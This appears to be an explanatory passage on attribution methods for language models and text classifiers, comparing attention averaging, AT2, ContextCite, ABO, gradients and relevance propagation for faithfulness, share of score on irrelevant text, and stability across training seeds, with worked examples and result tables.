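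The researchers wanted to know which sentences in the text had led the model to make a given statement, including any that it misread and that don't support the statement. To compute a sentence's attention score, they averaged each token's weight over all layers and heads, then added up the results for the sentence's tokens. To test the scores, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the same statement. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

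Their own method, ContextCite, works much like LIME but removes sentences instead of words and records the probability of the original statement. With 32 altered versions of each text, it matched or outperformed the other methods on two sets of questions and one set of news articles.

Averaged attention came close to ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi. Differences in which sentences the two models used can't explain this, because the researchers compared attention with the effects of removal within each model. A developer who had tested attention only on Llama would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to use it on Phi. Other attribution methods can have the same problem. In the tests with planted tokens, for example, gradient length worked better for BERT than for a BiLSTM.

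### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging gives every attention head the same influence, although some heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives an example from a newer version of Phi, which had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report. One head attended to the three distances in the report that mattered, while two others attended to unrelated words. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore developed AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a piece of text, *s*, is:

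score(*s*) = Σ θ × *a*(*s*)

The sum runs over every head in every layer. For each head, *a*(*s*) is the total attention on the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ is a coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the method ranks text exactly as averaged attention does.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, hiding each token with a probability of one half. They recorded how likely the model was to give its original response to each version. AT2 predicts that likelihood by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predictions and the recorded results.

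Suppose a model has answered a question about a museum's opening time, using a text with one sentence about opening times and one about parking. Head 1 gives 0.5 of its attention to the opening-time sentence and 0.1 to the parking sentence, and head 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With a coefficient of 0.5 for each head, the opening-time sentence scores 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and the parking sentence scores 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40, so parking looks more important. With coefficients of 1 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2, the opening-time sentence looks more important, scoring 0.51 against 0.17 for parking.

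The table compares both sets of predictions with the recorded results. The values are log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*, so 3 means a probability of about 95% and −3 means about 5%.

| Sentences left in the text | Recorded log-odds of the response | Prediction, equal coefficients | Prediction, learned coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Opening time only | 2 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
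| Parking only | −2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Neither | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation with the recorded results is 0.75 for equal coefficients and 0.99 for the learned ones.

### How well AT2 works and what it costs

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions. They also tested it on a version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the answer. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients throughout. It did about as well as ContextCite's removal method did with many removals, even for Phi, where averaged attention again did badly. Phi's attention weights therefore contained useful information that averaging obscured.

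Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, whereas the removal method needs at least 32 passes for similar results. At 32 passes per response, AT2 saves computation only when it is used to explain more than about 2,000 responses.

The coefficients transferred well between tasks. AT2 worked about equally well whether the researchers trained it on examples of the task or on a general collection of instructions and questions. Coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

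However, each model needs its own coefficients. Phi's largest were in the middle layers, while Llama's and Qwen's were spread more evenly. There is also no reason to expect head 4 in layer 19 to do the same job in different models.

AT2 might help find shortcuts because, unlike HTA, it does not need a known shortcut to choose the heads. A developer could learn one coefficient for each of BERT's 144 heads by removing words from reviews. But the coefficients reflect what is useful across the training examples, so a head that mattered only for an actor's name in 0.3% of the reviews would have little effect on the overall fit and could get a small coefficient.

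AT2 also adds up the effects of separate tokens and ignores interactions between them, such as the one between "not" and "good". A model attends to words that support different possible outputs. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, some of its attention may go to words that support "dog" even when it outputs "cat".

### Scores for irrelevant text

Besides finding important words, an attribution method should give uninformative ones little or no importance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested this by hiding a sentence with an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asking a model for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they calculated what share of the total score went to the general instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The rest went to text unrelated to the answer.

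They tested seven existing methods, including AT2 and attention rollout, and their own new method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). The table shows the percentage of each method's score that falls on relevant text for Llama-2-7B. TokenSHAP is a version of SHAP for language models, and AtMan measures the effect of reducing a model's attention to a token.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
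|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Size of the gradient | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 |

Even AT2 gave 79% of its total score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and 93% at 4,000. Its results were similar for Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, so this weakness was not specific to one model. For those two models, the share was about 95% at 10,000 tokens.

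These totals make the methods look worse at ranking words than they are. The first row implies that about 75 tokens were relevant at every length, so the longer texts had far more irrelevant tokens, and the combined share of the score on those tokens grew. With AT2, however, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times as much at 4,000.

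Even with a perfect ranking, the relevant words can have a low share of the total score. If ten relevant words score 5 each and 990 irrelevant words score 0.2 each, the ranking is perfect, but the relevant words have only 50 of the 248 points, or 20%. This helps explain how AT2 could do well in its creators' tests, which mostly depended on ranking, and badly in this one.

To test how well the methods identify words a model doesn't need, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long texts. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-14B then answered correctly.

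| Method | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Size of the gradient | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 |

With all three attribution methods, half of the text could be removed with almost no effect on the model's answers. The methods differed only when 90% or more was removed. So the lower half of an attribution list may be a reasonable guide to uninformative words, at least in long texts with a lot of irrelevant material.

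The upper half is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the misplaced score went to common words such as "the" and "is", and to sentence and paragraph breaks, so a score above zero doesn't mean a word is informative. A fixed cutoff would not work either, because the scores add up to 1, so the average score falls as a text gets longer.

### Changing the attention to see what happens

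ABO scores a token by how much extra attention to it would help the model produce a given output. It adds a number, α, to the token's attention score before the softmax, using the same number in every head and layer. If two tokens each have half of a head's attention, adding 1 to the score of one changes their weights to 0.73 and 0.27. ABO searches for the set of numbers that minimizes:

−log p(output) + λ × Σ σ(α)

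The first part gets smaller as the output becomes more likely. The second part penalizes large increases for many tokens. σ converts each α to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The final values of α are the tokens' scores.

ABO did best in most of these tests, but it doesn't quite measure what the model relied on. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong because it had misread or overlooked something. When they increased the attention on the overlooked words, the model solved 45 of the problems. Extra attention can evidently make a model use a word it had neglected. ABO might therefore give "good" a high score even if the classifier had ignored that word and labelled the review positive because of "Spielberg". ABO also needs a separate search for each text, and its results can vary between runs.

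### Training the same model again

Fine-tuning a model twice with different seeds usually changes the output layer's starting values, the order of the training texts, and which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training. None of this changes the task, so ideally the list of important words would stay the same.

Early studies found that attention attributions often didn't hold from one model to another. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports unstable attention in convolutional and recurrent classifiers, and *SEAT* (2022) describes ordinary attention as unstable across seeds. Zhou and colleagues' results for beer reviews, described earlier, also varied widely between runs of one BiLSTM.

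The numbers for BERT are better. In *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, Wu and Ong (2021) fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment tasks and correlated the words' scores between the two runs. Their attention method is similar to attention rollout but ignores the vector each position carries over from the previous layer. Relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing the score among the parts of the network according to how much each contributed.

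| Texts | Attention | Size of the gradient | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Tweets | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Full film reviews | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Attention was slightly less stable than the other two methods but still fairly consistent. Yet when Wu and Ong deleted words in order of their scores, the attention order reduced accuracy little more than a random order did. The other two methods were much better at finding words that mattered. So the attention scores were stable but not faithful, possibly because they mostly reflect patterns from BERT's pretraining, which both runs share.

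Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found even higher agreement for averaged attention. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five seeds and ranked the words in ten sentences by the attention they received, averaged over all layers and heads. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.956 after one pass through the training data and 0.965 after three. But 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons, and "not" and "bad" changed order in 40% of them.

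The researchers call these results preliminary, and they come from only ten sentences. The averages also include the early layers, where Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes attention less. Wang and colleagues used only the last layer's attention from [CLS], which may well vary more between seeds.

### Tasks with one decisive word and tasks with many clues

Attributions can be much less stable when many words contribute to the label. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, with 200 different seeds to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracy (95.0% to 95.7%) and used relevance propagation to score the words in two short texts.

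The correlation between the models' scores was only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. In one example, models trained with two of the seeds gave the highest scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third model emphasized words such as "government" and "European Union". All three models classified the text correctly. A developer who had trained only the third model would probably have found its explanation sensible, without knowing that equally good models gave a very different one.

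Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined why some tasks give more stable scores than others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They took 100 of the resulting models, all 100% accurate, and correlated each model's scores with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1 because the name got nearly all the relevance in every model.

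They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Stability for that class fell to about 0.7. An attribution method can't highlight a missing word, so the scores had to fall elsewhere. On average, the highest scores were at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

Scores can thus have a correlation of 0.7 across runs and still mean very little. If a method tends to give higher scores to certain positions, as Kamp and colleagues found for several methods, its scores will be similar across runs for that reason alone.

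The figures from the two studies are on different scales. A single model's scores correlate more strongly with an average over many models than with another single model's scores, because the average has less random variation. The correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two single models. On that scale, the correlations for the two French texts would be about 0.35 and 0.6, both still lower than the correlation for the class with no name.

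Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks and found that scores were more stable for scientific abstracts than for news and opinion. The vocabulary of astrophysics and number theory makes the abstracts easy to classify, but the texts also differed in length and language, so vocabulary may not be the only cause. If vocabulary is the main cause, a shortcut that always determines the label should appear in every run, while a director's name that occurs in a few film reviews, surrounded by words of praise, could move up or down the list.

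### When different attributions are both right

Two runs can also give different attributions because the models have learned to rely on different features, such as weight in one run of the cancer-risk task and clothing size in another. In that case, faithful attributions would have to differ.

Caraker and colleagues proved that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties when two features are so closely correlated that some training runs rely more on one and some more on the other. A ranking that is faithful to every model must change between runs, so one that stays the same must either rank the two features as tied or be wrong for some of the models. The proof covers features that are interchangeable in this sense, and the researchers do not claim to have extended it to attention weights.

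When attributions rank a word differently for two models, removing or replacing the word in each model's input can help show whether the models use it differently. If replacing "Spielberg" changes one BERT model's predictions but not another's, an attribution method should rank the name differently for the two. If the replacement has the same effect on both models, any difference in ranking probably comes from the attribution method.

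Differences between seeds also appear in vision transformers. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) classifies the explanations of such models as aligned, inverted or absent. With one training set-up, each of three seeds produced a different result.

The explanation method can also affect which model appears most stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three image networks that were all highly accurate on chest X-rays. With one heat-map method, InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations, with an overlap score of 0.777. With another, its score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranked first. A claim that one model has more stable explanations than another is therefore incomplete without the method.

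Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. For fine-tuned classifiers, this would show which words they tend to use and keep a researcher from reading too much into one run. But a developer usually deploys only one of those models. If that model has learned the shortcut from "Spielberg" and most of the others have not, the average will rank the name too low for that model.
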